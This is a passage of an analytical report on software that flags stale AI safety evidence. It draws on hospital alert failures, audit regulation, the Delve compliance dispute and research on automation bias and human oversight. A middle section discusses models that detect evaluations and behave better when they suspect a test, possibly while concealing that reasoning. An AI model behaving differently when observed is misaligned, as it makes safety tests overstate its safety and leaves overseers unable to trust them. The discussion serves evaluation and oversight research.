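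Wright and colleagues also surveyed 29 chief medical information officers, who oversee information technology at hospitals. Twenty-seven had seen at least one malfunction, and 19 saw them at least once a year. Eighteen named changes to codes or data fields as a cause, and 18 named upgrades to the patient record software. None was totally confident that the hospital's procedures would catch every malfunction before it reached users. The respondents were volunteers from a mailing list, and people with a malfunction to report may have been more likely to answer, so the survey doesn't show how common the problem is across hospitals.

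A larger collection of cases shows how many ways an alert can break. Wright, Ai and colleagues, in *Clinical decision support alert malfunctions* (2018), classified 68 malfunctions from 14 American sites:

| Cause | Cases |
|---|---|
| Staff built a sound design incorrectly | 14 |
| The design itself was wrong | 11 |
| A new code or term appeared, but nobody updated the alert | 10 |
| The patient record software had a defect | 10 |
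| Something went wrong when staff moved the alert between computer systems | 7 |
| The permitted values or their meaning changed | 6 |
| An outside service failed | 4 |
| The alert's text didn't match its logic | 3 |
| Staff wrongly switched an alert on or off | 2 |
| Staff edited a component without knowing that another alert used it | 1 |

In 31 of the 68 cases, the alert had worked at first and broken later. In 18 cases, the alert failed to appear when it should have, and in 33 it appeared when it shouldn't have. The missing alerts are probably undercounted, because users reported 37 of the 68 malfunctions and were much more likely to notice a wrong alert than a missing one. In one case, an outside service that advised on scans stopped returning results for four days. Alerts fell from more than 1,000 a day to none, and nobody complained. The hospital found out only because it monitored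 the number of alerts automatically.

Some failures occurred without a technical fault. One hospital relied on a staff member to switch on its flu vaccine reminder each year. In two of those years, that person was on leave and the reminder stayed off.

Keeping a tool's records up to date automatically doesn't solve the problem either. *Clinical decision support malfunctions related to medication routes* (Wright, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) describes an alert that suggested treatment for smokers who weren't taking any drug to help them quit. Its list of such drugs included varenicline, so when a varenicline nasal spray for dry eyes came on the market, the software automatically added it. The alert then treated smokers who used the spray as if they were already taking a drug to help them quit. One of the researchers discovered the error after seeing an advertisement for the spray on Facebook.

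*A scoping review of rule-based clinical decision support malfunctions* (2024) found at least 130 malfunctions of this general kind described in the research literature by 2022. The cases come from hospitals that investigated their alerts, so they show how silent failures happen but not how often they occur.

A tool for safety evidence could have the same faults. Suppose the trace links for a red-team test refer to a misuse filter by name. Engineers install a new filter under a new name and leave the old entry in the records. The old entry never changes again, so the tool never flags the test. Or suppose the tool stops flagging a claim once the claim has a recent red-team test, and someone files a five-minute automated check under "red-team tests". The tool would stop flagging the claim even though the check, like the nasal spray, has the right label but doesn't do the job.

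A tracing tool could have prevented the amiodarone failure if someone had linked the reminder to the drug's code. Wright and colleagues recommended similar software in 2016, to show which alerts a change to a code will affect. But that software would have its own links and codes to maintain, which could break in the same way.

### How likely is silence to be wrong?

When the noisy tool from the earlier example works, one of its 785 unflagged checks involves stale evidence, or about 0.13%. If the tool has broken and raises no flags at all, all 1,000 checks go unflagged, including the 20 where the evidence is stale, or 2%. That rate is about 16 times as high, but a reviewer who looks at a single unflagged item sees the same thing in both cases.

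A reviewer might notice if a tool that normally raised 43 flags per change suddenly raised none. A partial failure is harder to spot. If the tool lost its trace links to a fifth of the evidence, and those items were as likely to be stale as the rest, it would still raise about 34 flags per change on average.

| State of the tool | Flags over five changes | Stale items with no flag | Chance that silence is wrong |
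|---|---|---|---|
| Working | 215 | 1 | 0.13% |
| Links to a fifth of the evidence lost | 172 | 5 | 0.6% |
| Completely broken | 0 | 20 | 2% |

The number of flags falls by only a fifth. Since most flags were false, a busy team might welcome the drop as an improvement.

A reviewer usually doesn't know whether the tool works. If *b* is the probability that it has completely broken, the chance that an unflagged item is stale is:

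(0.02*b* + 0.001(1 − *b*)) / (*b* + 0.785(1 − *b*))

The numerator is the probability that an item is stale and unflagged, and the denominator is the probability that it is unflagged. If *b* is 10%, the result is about 0.36%, nearly three times the figure for a tool known to work.

This matters even though it sounds small, because it applies to every unflagged item. With a 10% chance of a complete failure, the expected number of stale items left after five changes is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 20 = 2.9. Two of those 2.9 come from the possibility that the tool has broken. Halving the chance of failure would lower the expected number by about 0.95, while raising the working tool's catch rate from 95% to 99% would lower it by about 0.7. A developer that works only on improving the tool, without checking whether it still runs, may therefore have its priorities wrong.

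The same arithmetic can compare the tool with people. Suppose a careful review by hand finds 80% of stale items and leaves four. Reviewers who investigate every flag but never check unflagged items leave 1 + 19*b* stale items on average, which is fewer than four as long as *b* is below about 16%. So a tool that rarely fails could beat a thorough hand review on average, even if nobody checked the items it didn't flag. But hand review would leave about four stale items each time, whereas the tool would usually leave one and occasionally leave all 20.

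The assumed catch rate of 95% may also be too high. *Clinical Decision Support Malfunction* (Patient Safety Solutions, 2016) reports that hospitals' ordering systems failed to flag 39% of potentially harmful drug orders and 13% of potentially fatal ones in a 2015 Leapfrog Group assessment. An evidence tool that missed 39% of stale items would leave about eight of the 20 undetected, even without malfunctioning.

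Misses can also come in clusters when several pieces of evidence share an assumption that isn't recorded in the tool. If three evidence items support a claim and each has an independent 0.13% chance of being stale without a flag, the chance that all three are is about two in a billion. But in the example of the assistant that gained web browsing, one unrecorded assumption could make all three items stale at once, so having three would give much less protection against missed invalidations than if they were independent.

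### Changes that no trace link records

A tool can work correctly and still miss a change that happens outside its records. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* (Al Wahsh, Juskewitch and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at the Mayo Clinic that warned staff when a patient's isolation precautions didn't match the patient's infection. Overrides of this alert rose sharply in April 2023. A technical team found no error in its logic and no change to the software, but around that time the clinic had stopped requiring everyone to wear masks against COVID-19.

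Mayo could see this in its data because staff were overriding more alerts. An evidence tool would probably give no such sign.

A model can also change in a way that its developer didn't intend or record. For example, it may become more likely to suspect that it is being tested. Most tests of a model's behaviour support a claim about real use only if the model behaves similarly in tests and in use. If it behaves better whenever it suspects a test, the results make it look safer than it is.

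This concern applies to current models. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that its newest model said more often than its other recent models that it suspected it was being tested, and acknowledged that this made the model's behaviour in real use harder to predict. In December, AISI reported that in the great majority of its alignment evaluations, an early version of the same model had considered the possibility that it was being tested.

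A model that suspects a test might do what it would have done anyway, but its suspicion makes good results harder to interpret. When AISI repeated a scenario in which an earlier Claude model had misbehaved, newer models misbehaved less and mentioned more often that they might be in a test. They may have become safer, better at recognising tests, or both.

An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never when it suspects a test. The old version suspects a test in 20% of trials, so testers see it misbehave in 1.6% of all trials. The new version suspects a test in 90% of trials, so they see it misbehave in only 0.2%. The model looks eight times safer, although its behaviour in real use hasn't changed. This is the worst case, since a real model might behave only slightly better when it suspects a test.

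The same problem weakens the guarantee from a long run of clean results, such as the 299 trials needed to put a failure rate below 1 in 100. If the model suspected a test in 90% of those trials, and suspicion might have changed its behaviour, only about 30 trials are evidence of how it behaves when it doesn't suspect one. Thirty clean trials are only enough to put the failure rate below about 1 in 10.

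An evidence tool could easily make this worse. When new training changes the weights, the tool flags the old test. The developer reruns it, the model passes, and the tool marks the evidence as current. But nobody has checked whether the test still predicts behaviour in real use. That assumption may have been reasonable for the old model but poor for the new one. Rerunning the test can't show whether it holds, because the new model may recognise the repeated test too.

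Developers could record the assumption that the model behaves the same way in tests as in real use, and link every behavioural test to it. They could then flag all of those tests whenever the model mentions testing more often than before. This works only if the model writes it down when it suspects a test. AISI found that leading models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. A model might therefore recognise more tests while mentioning them less, and the tool would flag nothing.

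## What auditing shows about reliance on automated tools

Financial auditors have already faced several of these problems. An auditor signs an opinion on whether a company's accounts give a fair picture, often using evidence from software that gathered or sorted the company's records. If the software is wrong, the auditor is still responsible for the opinion.

Audit firms also have to decide whether a tool they tested last year is still reliable after an update. Safety evidence about an AI model can go stale in the same way.

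The comparison has limits. Auditors answer to a regulator and examine companies that other people run, while AI developers mostly review evidence about their own products. An AI model may also change during the review, whereas the accounts for a finished year do not change during an audit.

### Six firms and their tools

In its *Thematic Review* (2025), the UK's audit regulator, the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), examined how the six largest audit firms certify automated tools. Certifying a tool means checking that it is reliable and suitable for audits. The firms supplied the information in 2024, so their practices may have changed since.

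All six firms had a process for certifying tools before use, but none formally measured whether the tools made audits better. When firms did monitor a tool, they mostly counted how many teams used it, typically for licensing purposes. One firm set usage targets, which reward teams for using a tool whether or not it helps. An AI developer would make the same mistake if it judged an evidence tool by how many flags its staff had closed.

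Firms typically recertified a tool only when it changed, and they mostly relied on informal ways of noticing such changes. They expected the tool's owner, the employee responsible for it, to recognise when a change called for recertification. Owners usually help to approve changes, so they are well placed to know about them. However, an owner who would have to organise the recertification also has a reason to consider a change minor. The FRC encouraged firms to ask whether recertification is needed as a standard part of approving any change.

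Two firms asked owners to confirm every year whether anything significant had changed and whether the certification documents were up to date. One firm allowed no more than three years between certifications, even for an unaltered tool. The FRC welcomed this limit because an unaltered tool can stop fitting the firm's audit methods. Three years would be far too long for a frontier model, since Google DeepMind would make about 90 releases in that time at its recent pace.

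The review also found gaps that would matter for a tool tracking safety evidence:

- Only two firms wrote a tool's limitations into its certification form. The others said that they covered limitations in training and guidance where relevant.
- Some older tools had never gone through formal certification, because firms had introduced them before the process existed.
- Firms generally didn't monitor whether teams were using the current version of a tool. They relied on controls that blocked or removed old versions.

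Firms kept the certification records centrally, so an auditor could use an approved tool without seeing the tests behind the approval. This is sensible, because no audit team has time to retest every tool. But a tool with an out-of-date certification looks the same as any other on the approved list. The auditor relies on a colleague to have noticed the lapse, much as a safety reviewer relies on software to have flagged evidence that may no longer be valid.

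The review shows that large firms supervised by a regulator had used some of these tools for several years without measuring how they affected audit quality. This evidence is about procedures, and it comes from the firms' own answers, their documents and a small sample of tools. It doesn't show that an outdated certification ever led to a bad audit.

### The regulator's guidance on AI

In 2024 the six firms were using generative AI for things like chatbots, but not yet in the tools that produce audit evidence. Some of those tools did use machine learning, and the firms acknowledged that their certification processes might not cover the added risks. The FRC urged them to fix this as soon as possible. FRC (2025) announced the review together with its first guidance on AI in audits, which mainly covers how firms should document such tools.

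In March 2026 the regulator, the FRC, went further with its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (2026). Agentic systems pursue a goal over several steps with some independence. According to the FRC's *Innovative new guidance supports audit firm adoption of emerging AI technologies* (2026), the guidance codifies good practice and isn't a response to failures that inspectors had found. The FRC also stressed there that the human auditor is accountable whatever the tool does.

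The guidance gives five reasons why a firm "may choose" to recertify a tool. The table applies them to safety evidence.

| Reason to recertify an audit tool | Equivalent for safety evidence | Could software detect it? |
|---|---|---|
| An update materially alters the tool's performance | Retraining changes how the model behaves | It can detect the update, but not the effect without a test |
| The firm wants to use the tool for something materially different | A chatbot tested on booking appointments starts to answer questions about drug doses | Only if someone recorded the original use |
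| Users observe problems with its performance | Attacks get past a misuse filter that had passed its tests | Partly, if the developer monitors the filter |
| Standards, regulatory guidance or internal policies change | The developer adopts a stricter definition of serious harm | Only if someone links the definition to the evidence |
| A certain amount of time has passed | A test is six months old | Yes |

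This list is better than "recertify when the tool changes" because four of the five reasons can apply to a tool that nobody has changed. But the reason about updates is circular. A firm may need to test an updated tool to find out whether its performance has materially changed, and that test is a large part of recertification. If the firm guesses that the change is immaterial and skips the test, nothing will show whether it guessed right. Anthropic's "significantly more capable" condition has a similar weakness.

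The guidance also warns that fine-tuning a model can undermine reliance on its vendor's tests, so a company that further trains a model it bought can't simply cite those tests.

The FRC accepts that people may review a tool's output less thoroughly if the tool has done well in testing and staff know how to use it. This is reasonable, since otherwise a reliable tool would save no work. But if an update makes the test stale, the firm loses its reason for reviewing lightly, and a light review is also less likely to reveal that the tool has got worse. A developer could reduce this risk by recording that the level of human review depends on the test, and reconsidering that level whenever the test is flagged.

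One of the guidance's examples shows how an auditor can misuse a tool's correct output. The tool searches contracts for leases and summarises the ones it finds. The auditor treats the output as a summary of the whole contract, and so never looks for other obligations that belong in the accounts. A safety reviewer could make the same mistake by assuming that a test has no problems because a tool didn't flag it.

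For some kinds of output, the guidance suggests that reviewers form their own view and compare it with the tool's output. For example, an auditor might list a client's main risks independently instead of only reading the AI's list. That would catch omissions, which are hard to see in a well-written list.

The FRC's *Annual Review of Audit Quality 2026* (July 2026) reports that audit quality across the market was broadly stable, with sustained improvement among the largest firms. Inspectors still found problems in areas that require judgement and a willingness to challenge the client, such as valuations. The review says new technology brings both opportunities and risks, but we can't infer the effect of automated tools from these overall results. Quality could have stayed stable because the tools made little difference, or because they helped in some audits and hurt in others.

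### Reliance and loss of skill

*The Theory of Technology Dominance* (Arnold and Sutton, 1998) is the best-known account of how auditors come to depend on decision aids, which are programs that recommend a judgement, such as how risky a client is. According to the theory, people with little experience of a task tend to rely on the aid. Experienced people rely on it mainly when the task is complex, they know the aid well and it works through the problem much as they would.

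Arnold and Sutton regard reliance on a decision aid as useful when the user's expertise matches the aid's. It becomes dangerous when a novice uses an aid built for experts, because the novice can't tell when its advice is wrong. The aid's advice then largely determines the decision, even though the novice formally makes it.

The theory's most worrying claim is that, in the long run, experts who keep using an aid may lose skills they no longer practise, and novices may never acquire them. Arnold and Sutton also predicted that the profession as a whole would learn more slowly, since fewer people would be working through hard cases and finding better methods.

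*Audit Support System Design and the Declarative Knowledge of Long-Term Users* (Dowling, Leech and Moroney, 2008) gives some support to the claim that relying on automated tools weakens auditors' skills. It compared auditors whose firms used different kinds of software. When working without the software, auditors used to more restrictive systems were worse at identifying a client's business risks. But the firms may also have differed in training or hiring, which could explain the result.

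*The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion* (Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues, 2023) describes an accounting firm whose staff had relied for years on software to handle fixed assets, such as buildings and machinery. When the firm stopped using the software, the staff found they could no longer do the work properly. Neither they nor their managers had noticed their skills declining while the software was in use. The study covers only one firm, so we can't infer from it how often this happens, but it shows why a company might not anticipate the problem.

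Loss of skill matters most when the tool fails. In the earlier example, a careful review by hand found 80% of stale evidence and missed four of 20 stale items. Suppose reviewers spend three years judging only what the tool flags, and their success rate without it falls to 50%. If the tool then breaks and they notice, they can go back to reviewing by hand, but they will miss ten stale items instead of four. The company would still have a written manual process, but its reviewers would be much worse at carrying it out than before it bought the tool.

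The FRC's 2026 guidance mentions the erosion of human knowledge and expertise as a risk to audit firms but does not discuss it further, because it covers only the quality of individual audits. That limit is defensible, but it leaves firms without advice on a problem that inspecting one audit at a time would probably miss.

In one respect, AI developers may be less at risk than auditors of losing skills by relying on automated tools. Auditing methods have stayed similar for decades, so auditors have a stable body of skill to lose. Safety testing for frontier models is only a few years old, and its methods are still changing, so reviewers have to keep learning. But a young field also has fewer experienced people to notice when newcomers have learned only to operate the tool.

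### When auditors discount an algorithm

Auditors don't always defer to software. *Man Versus Machine* (Commerford, Dennis and colleagues, 2022) tests whether they give it too little weight. Auditors in the experiment considered a complex estimate in a client's accounts, such as a bank's prediction of how many of its loans will go bad. All of them received evidence that contradicted management's figure. Some learned that the evidence came from a human specialist at their firm, and others that it came from the firm's AI system.

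The auditors who received evidence from the AI system proposed smaller corrections to the accounts than the other group did. The difference was greater when management had based its estimate on relatively objective inputs. The evidence supported the same conclusion in both groups, so the auditors were reacting to its source. Researchers call this algorithm aversion, a tendency to give advice less weight because a computer produced it.

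Two studies outside auditing help explain when people rely on automated tools. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) found that seeing an algorithm make forecasting mistakes made people less willing to use it, even if they had also seen it beat a human forecaster. *Algorithm Appreciation* (Logg, Minson and Moore, 2019) found that ordinary people gave more weight to advice when they thought it came from an algorithm. Professionals who regularly made forecasts gave the algorithm's advice less weight than ordinary people did, which made their answers less accurate.

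People are more likely to defer to an automated tool when they lack experience and have no strong view of their own. They are more likely to discount its advice when they are experienced, when they have seen it make mistakes, or when the advice contradicts a figure that someone else has already defended. These tendencies come from different tasks and groups, and no single experiment has tested them all together.

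Both tendencies could keep stale evidence in the safety case. A flag means that a test the team has been relying on may be worthless, and accepting that may delay a release. An experienced reviewer who has also seen many false flags has several reasons to discount a new one. When the tool raises no flag, the reviewer has no reason to resist, because that is the result everybody hopes for. The same person could therefore be too sceptical of the tool's flags and too trusting when it raises none.

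This is a prediction, since Commerford and colleagues didn't study safety reviewers. It would be fairly easy to check. Researchers could give reviewers the same note that an evidence item is out of date, tell half of them it came from a colleague and the rest that it came from a tool, and count how many in each group order a new test.

### Thousands of exceptions

Auditors traditionally examine a sample of a company's transactions. Software can now examine all of them and pick out unusual ones, which auditors call exceptions. The FRC points out that such a procedure may give less conclusive evidence about each transaction than traditional testing does.

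Suppose a company has a million accounting entries, 20 of which are fraudulent. A tool flags 10,000 entries as unusual, including 16 of the 20. Checking every flag would take 833 hours at five minutes each, but the auditor has only 100 hours.

An auditor who picks 100 entries at random from the full million has about a 0.2% chance of including a fraudulent one. Picking the 100 at random from the flagged entries raises that chance to about 15%, so the same amount of work is roughly 75 times as likely to reveal the fraud. However, 99.84% of the tool's flags are false, and the auditor will probably still miss the fraud.

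The auditor can do better by looking for patterns before opening individual entries. The *Guide to Audit Data Analytics* (2017), from the American Institute of CPAs, describes grouping and filtering exceptions when there are too many to examine individually. Perhaps 9,000 of the flags come from a year-end routine that the auditor already understands and can test as a group. If the 16 fraudulent entries are among the other 1,000, a sample of 100 from those has about an 80% chance of including at least one. But if the fraudster used the year-end routine as cover, the filter removes the fraudulent entries from the set being sampled.

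Grouping flags would also suit safety evidence. If a tool flags every test after one round of fine-tuning, a reviewer could consider the flags together, first working out what the training changed and then deciding which tests that change could affect.

Sampling would carry over less well to safety cases. An auditor who checks 100 flagged entries and finds nothing wrong can say with 95% confidence that fewer than 3% of the flagged entries are wrong. That may be good enough for accounts, because auditors offer reasonable rather than absolute assurance, and small errors in a large company's books don't usually mislead anyone. In a safety case, the same result would mean that up to 3% of the flagged items could be stale. If one of those is the only trial supporting a claim about biological weapons, the claim no longer has valid support, however low the overall percentage. A developer can sample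 among items that matter about equally, but it has to check the critical ones individually.

### The dispute over Delve

The auditors discussed so far were trying to do their jobs. A 2026 dispute concerned a worse possibility, that a company's software had produced evidence and conclusions that nobody independently checked.

Delve is an American start-up that sells software that businesses use to show they meet security and privacy standards. Many of its customers wanted a SOC 2 report, in which an independent auditor gives an opinion on a company's security controls. A "Type II" report covers whether the controls worked over a period of time. Customers and investors often ask for one before trusting a company with their data.

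*Delve* (DeepDelver, 2026), a pseudonymous article published in March, accused the start-up Delve of faking compliance. DeepDelver claimed to work for one of Delve's customers and to have investigated with people from several others. According to the article, the software came with minutes of board meetings that had never happened and with ready-made security incidents, which customers could accept with a click. It also said that customers' public security pages listed protections before the customers had done any work, and alleged that Delve wrote the auditors' conclusions itself and that the audit firms rubber-stamped them.

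The article drew on a leaked spreadsheet with links to hundreds of reports. *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026), a summary by the cybersecurity research firm IANS, gives the main figures. Of 494 SOC 2 reports, 493 contained nearly identical standard text, including the same grammatical errors. In all 259 Type II reports, the auditor's conclusions were identical word for word, including a sentence with a missing word.

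Delve denied the accusations in its *Response to Misleading Claims*. It said that it doesn't issue reports, and that licensed auditors independently test the controls and reach their own opinions. It described the ready-made minutes and policies as templates that customers were responsible for correcting, and said it expected similar wording from companies that follow the same standards. Accorp, one of the audit firms that DeepDelver named, publicly denied any affiliation with Delve, according to the consultancy Development Corporate.

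The identical text is weak evidence that the auditors skipped their tests. Audit opinions follow standard forms, and a shared template would reproduce the same typing errors in every report even if the auditors had tested everything properly. The identical conclusions are stronger evidence. If honest testing led to a different conclusion for 2% of companies, the chance of 259 identical conclusions would be about 0.5%. But companies can fix problems before the auditor reports, which would make identical conclusions more likely. The pattern is a good reason to look at the auditors' working papers, because only those could show whether the tests took place.

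Delve's own account also describes customers receiving a draft report to edit before the auditors tested the controls. An auditor can still be independent after seeing a draft, but this order is risky because it is easier to confirm a conclusion already written than to reach one from the evidence. An evidence tool that filled in "no effect" for a reviewer to sign would create the same risk.

Delve shifted its position somewhat in its next reply, *Delve sets the record straight on anonymous attacks*. Its chief executive, Karun Kaushik, blamed a cyberattack and a smear campaign, and said the posts mixed fabricated claims with material taken out of context. He also admitted that the company had grown quickly and "fell short of the standard we hold ourselves to". Delve promised to drop audit firms that didn't meet its standards, offer all active customers a free new audit, and halt any automation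 that interacted with auditors' work. It also promised customers direct contact with their auditors and clearer labels on templates.

Wispr Flow, a Delve customer, found gaps "between policy and implementation" in an internal audit and hired one of Delve's rivals, the magazine Inc. reported. Another customer, Bland, said it was hiring an independent auditor as a precaution. By early April the start-up programme Y Combinator had removed Delve, The Tech (2026), MIT's student newspaper, reported. One of Delve's two founders described this as "parting ways", and both continued to deny the allegations. Wispr Flow's gaps suggest that at least one customer's documents described security measures it didn't fully have, but none of this settles whether Delve or the auditors committed fraud.

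If the central allegations are true, the problem was fabrication, which is different from the overreliance in the experiments. The students who trusted a faulty cockpit aid believed it was working. Better training or design might have helped them, but neither would stop someone who intends to produce a false report.

The customers are a more mixed group. Some probably believed that the software had collected real evidence and that an auditor had checked it, which would be honest overreliance. DeepDelver describes being reassured by the well-known companies on Delve's client list, but also admits that their own company adopted policies it knew were inaccurate, because nobody had time to rewrite them. The company knowingly used these documents because the software made it easy, which is different from both fabrication by the vendor and misplaced trust.

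An AI developer could end up in that last position without a dishonest supplier. If a tool offers a ready-made statement that a model update "does not affect prior safety evidence", an engineer who doubts it but has a release due the next day might click "accept", and the record would look as if the engineer had made a considered judgement.

Simple spot checks are much better at catching widespread fabrication than ordinary stale evidence. IANS advised companies to pick five to ten controls at random and confirm that current evidence for them exists. DeepDelver alleged that more than half of the measures on the security page were never implemented. If half of a list is false, five random checks have a 97% chance of finding at least one false entry. But when 2% of evidence items are stale, as in the earlier example, even ten checks have only an 18% chance of finding one.

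## Whether answering flags amounts to human oversight

A reviewer can close every flag a tool raises without overseeing the model change. Human oversight means that a person supervises a system, usually with the power to influence what it does. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) argue in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* that its main purpose is to reduce risk, so it is effective only if the person can do that.

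### What a reviewer needs besides a signature

Sterz and colleagues set four conditions. The person needs causal power, meaning the ability to change what happens, and epistemic access, meaning enough knowledge of the situation to see the risk and know what would reduce it. They also need self-control, including the ability to stay focused on the task, and they must want to reduce the risk.

For model changes, these four conditions translate roughly into five practical ones. Information and competence together give the reviewer epistemic access. Time protects self-control, because a rushed reviewer can't attend to the evidence. Independence protects the reviewer's intentions.

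| Condition | What the reviewer needs | How someone can sign without it |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The power to stop or delay the change | The release goes ahead whatever the reviewer writes |
| Information | Knowledge of what changed, what the tests covered and what the tool can't detect | The screen lists six flagged items and hides the other 194 |
| Competence | The ability to judge whether an old test still supports its claim | The reviewer knows the tool but has never run a red-team test |
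| Time | Enough hours to read, think and order new tests | The company allows two hours for 43 flags |
| Independence | No personal reason to prefer one answer | The reviewer is also responsible for releasing on schedule |

The EU's AI Act has a similar list for high-risk AI systems. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which includes the July 2026 amendments, the people who oversee such a system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the duties for high-risk systems start to apply in December 2027 at the earliest.

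Article 14 of the AI Act concerns high-risk systems in use, so it generally wouldn't govern a developer's internal decision about whether a test is still valid. Judged by its standard, though, evidence tools have a weakness. A reviewer can easily disregard a flag, but a wrong "no effect" result raises no flag, so the reviewer has to discover the error before reversing it. Awareness of automation bias may not help much in finding such errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act*, a legal analysis, argues that the awareness duty is hard to enforce and that the Act doesn't do enough about the design and working conditions that cause the bias.

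Rules like these also assume that people can do the job. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents and found little evidence for that assumption. Seven called for "meaningful" human input, but none defined it precisely. Green wants agencies to show by experiment, before adopting an algorithm, that people can oversee it. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents, similarly measures how often human review succeeds, or at least states the assumed rate. An AI developer could do the same for its evidence tool, since a policy of having a person review every flag doesn't show how many stale items that person finds.

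### The argument that flags hollow out oversight

The case against these tools has four premises:

1. Oversight needs a person's own judgement that the evidence still supports the claim.
2. Flags steer that person's attention towards the problems the tool can detect.
3. If many flags are false, people learn to dismiss them, and if there are few flags, people learn to trust silence.
4. Organisations then count cleared flags as proof of oversight.

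If all four are true, a developer could have a complete record of approvals even though nobody had judged whether its safety evidence was still valid. It might be worse off than a developer with no tool, which would at least know it had no such record.

### A perfect tool and a reviewer who always agrees

One objection to the first premise is that nobody personally checks everything they rely on. For example, an auditor may use software that a colleague has certified, and we usually still call that auditing.

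*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983), a paper about factories, power plants and cockpits, explains why this kind of reliance is hard to avoid. When a computer can make decisions faster than a person and use more information, the person can check only at a higher level whether the decisions seem acceptable. But if the company automated the work because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear how a person can tell which decisions to accept, so Bainbridge calls this checking "an impossible task".

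Two reviewers check the verdicts of a hypothetical tool that is never wrong about which evidence a change has made stale. One reads every test report and reaches a verdict before looking at the tool's. The other clicks "agree" without reading anything. After 1,000 verdicts, both have agreed with the tool every time.

Neither reviewer has changed a decision, so neither has made the model any safer. According to Green, several policy documents warn that decisions should count as fully automated if people agree with an algorithm too often. But the agreement rate is a bad test of oversight, because the careful reviewer could disagree with a perfect tool only by making a mistake.

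If the careful reviewer's judgements are reliable and independent of the tool, the company can use the earlier formula for failure-free trials to conclude from 1,000 agreements that the tool's error rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence. The other reviewer's 1,000 clicks provide no evidence of the tool's accuracy, because that reviewer would have agreed with a broken tool too. In practice, nobody knows in advance that a tool is perfect, and an update could make it worse.

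So the first premise is too strong. Someone must either judge the evidence or have good grounds for trusting the tool with that kind of evidence. A company might reasonably let a well-tested tool decide whether an update affects a server's limit on refunds. But people must still judge some of the evidence themselves to provide the grounds for that trust.

A stricter rule, requiring reviewers to decide exactly as they would have without the tool, would make the tool pointless because it could not improve their reviews. Green discusses a similar problem in *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 case in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a computer's risk score when sentencing. The court upheld Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score, but as Green points out, a score that may never alter a decision has no use.

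### Where reviewers would have looked otherwise

Good evidence supports the second premise, that flags steer attention. Green cites experiments with simulated bail and sentencing decisions in which risk scores led judges, law students and members of the public to give more weight to risk and less to other considerations. People can make this shift without realising it.

But reviewers have limited time, so something will always influence what they look at, and people without a tool miss problems too. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, studied the Los Angeles court that decides debt cases in which the defendant hasn't responded. Court staff receive as many as 30,000 requests for default judgment a year. The court's lawyers spend about four minutes on each case and must check more than a dozen legal requirements, which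 leaves less than 20 seconds for each. The court granted all 92 requests in a sample, although six had defects that should have prevented a judgment, such as a claim made too late.

Worledge and colleagues then trained 66 law students to review such cases and randomly gave some of them an AI assistant. For each requirement, the assistant indicated whether the case met it and quoted the relevant passages from the file. Students with the assistant were 5.3 percentage points more accurate on average across the requirements and took about a quarter less time. The gains were largest when students had to search many pages for a particular fact.

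This is encouraging for evidence tools, because a reviewer who wants to know whether a trial took place offline may also have to search a long report. But the students had to decide on every requirement, whether or not the assistant had found a problem. A reviewer whose tool lists only six of 200 evidence items doesn't have to decide on the rest. The study also scored only the requirements on a fixed list, so we can't tell whether the assistant made students less likely to notice other problems.

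An invented example shows how much that could matter. Twenty evidence items are stale, 15 because of recorded changes to the system and five because how the system is used or the state of knowledge has changed. Reviewers working by hand find 80% of each kind, or 16 items in total. A tool catches 95% of the first kind and none of the second.

| How reviewers work | Found of the 15 | Found of the 5 | Total |
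|---|---|---|---|
| By hand | 12 | 4 | 16 |
| With the tool, looking only at flags | 14.25 | 0 | 14.25 |
| With the tool, still finding 40% of what it can't detect | 14.25 | 2 | 16.25 |

With the tool, reviewers match their old total if they still find 35% of the items that the tool can't detect. Their search can therefore get much worse before the tool does harm, but they still have to search. The calculation treats all stale items as equally important. If the five undetectable ones support the claims about the worst dangers, reviewers would have to find more than 35% of them.

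### Too many flags or too few

The third premise looks suspicious because it counts against a tool whether the tool raises many flags or few. Neither effect is inevitable. Some hospital alerts improved care even though doctors dismissed most of them. The students in the cockpit experiment did better overall with an imperfect aid. The law students usually noticed when the AI assistant was wrong, although they sometimes accepted a mistake that unaided students avoided.

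*READY or Not* cites less favourable evidence from an analysis of 106 studies, in which people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two would have done alone. People may still have done better with AI than without it, but when a team does worse than the AI alone, the human is adding mistakes. The law students with the assistant scored slightly higher than the assistant alone on six of seven requirements, but this advantage could have been due to chance.

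These results may differ because some answers are easier to check than others. Green describes police in London who believed that a live facial recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. An officer comparing two blurry faces can't look up the right answer, while the law students could read the cited page. Worledge and colleagues suggest that AI may help most when people can verify an answer faster than they could produce it.

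Questions about safety evidence fall on both sides of that line. A reviewer can check from the records whether a trial took place offline, but must retest the model to learn what fine-tuning did to it. We should therefore expect the third premise to hold more strongly for fine-tuning than for a new browser, although this is an inference from other settings.

Reviewers will probably also become less attentive when a tool rarely flags anything, and making the tool more accurate doesn't solve this. Bainbridge cites research showing that even highly motivated people can't watch effectively for more than about half an hour when very little happens. A plant therefore needs an automatic alarm, but then someone has to notice when the alarm fails. The half-hour limit doesn't apply directly to release reviewers, because they don't monitor a dial continuously. But a reviewer who has found nothing wrong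 in 50 unflagged reports will probably read the next one less carefully.

The strength of these effects at an AI developer is unknown. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports that most work on human oversight of AI is either largely conceptual or uses controlled, mostly artificial tasks. Research on how people oversee AI in their jobs has barely begun.

### What a log of cleared flags proves

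A defender of the tools could answer the fourth premise by arguing that keeping a log is better than keeping none. If reviewers work from memory and conversation, an investigator may never learn who decided that an old test was still valid. A tool can record who made the decision, when and why, so that an auditor can review it later.

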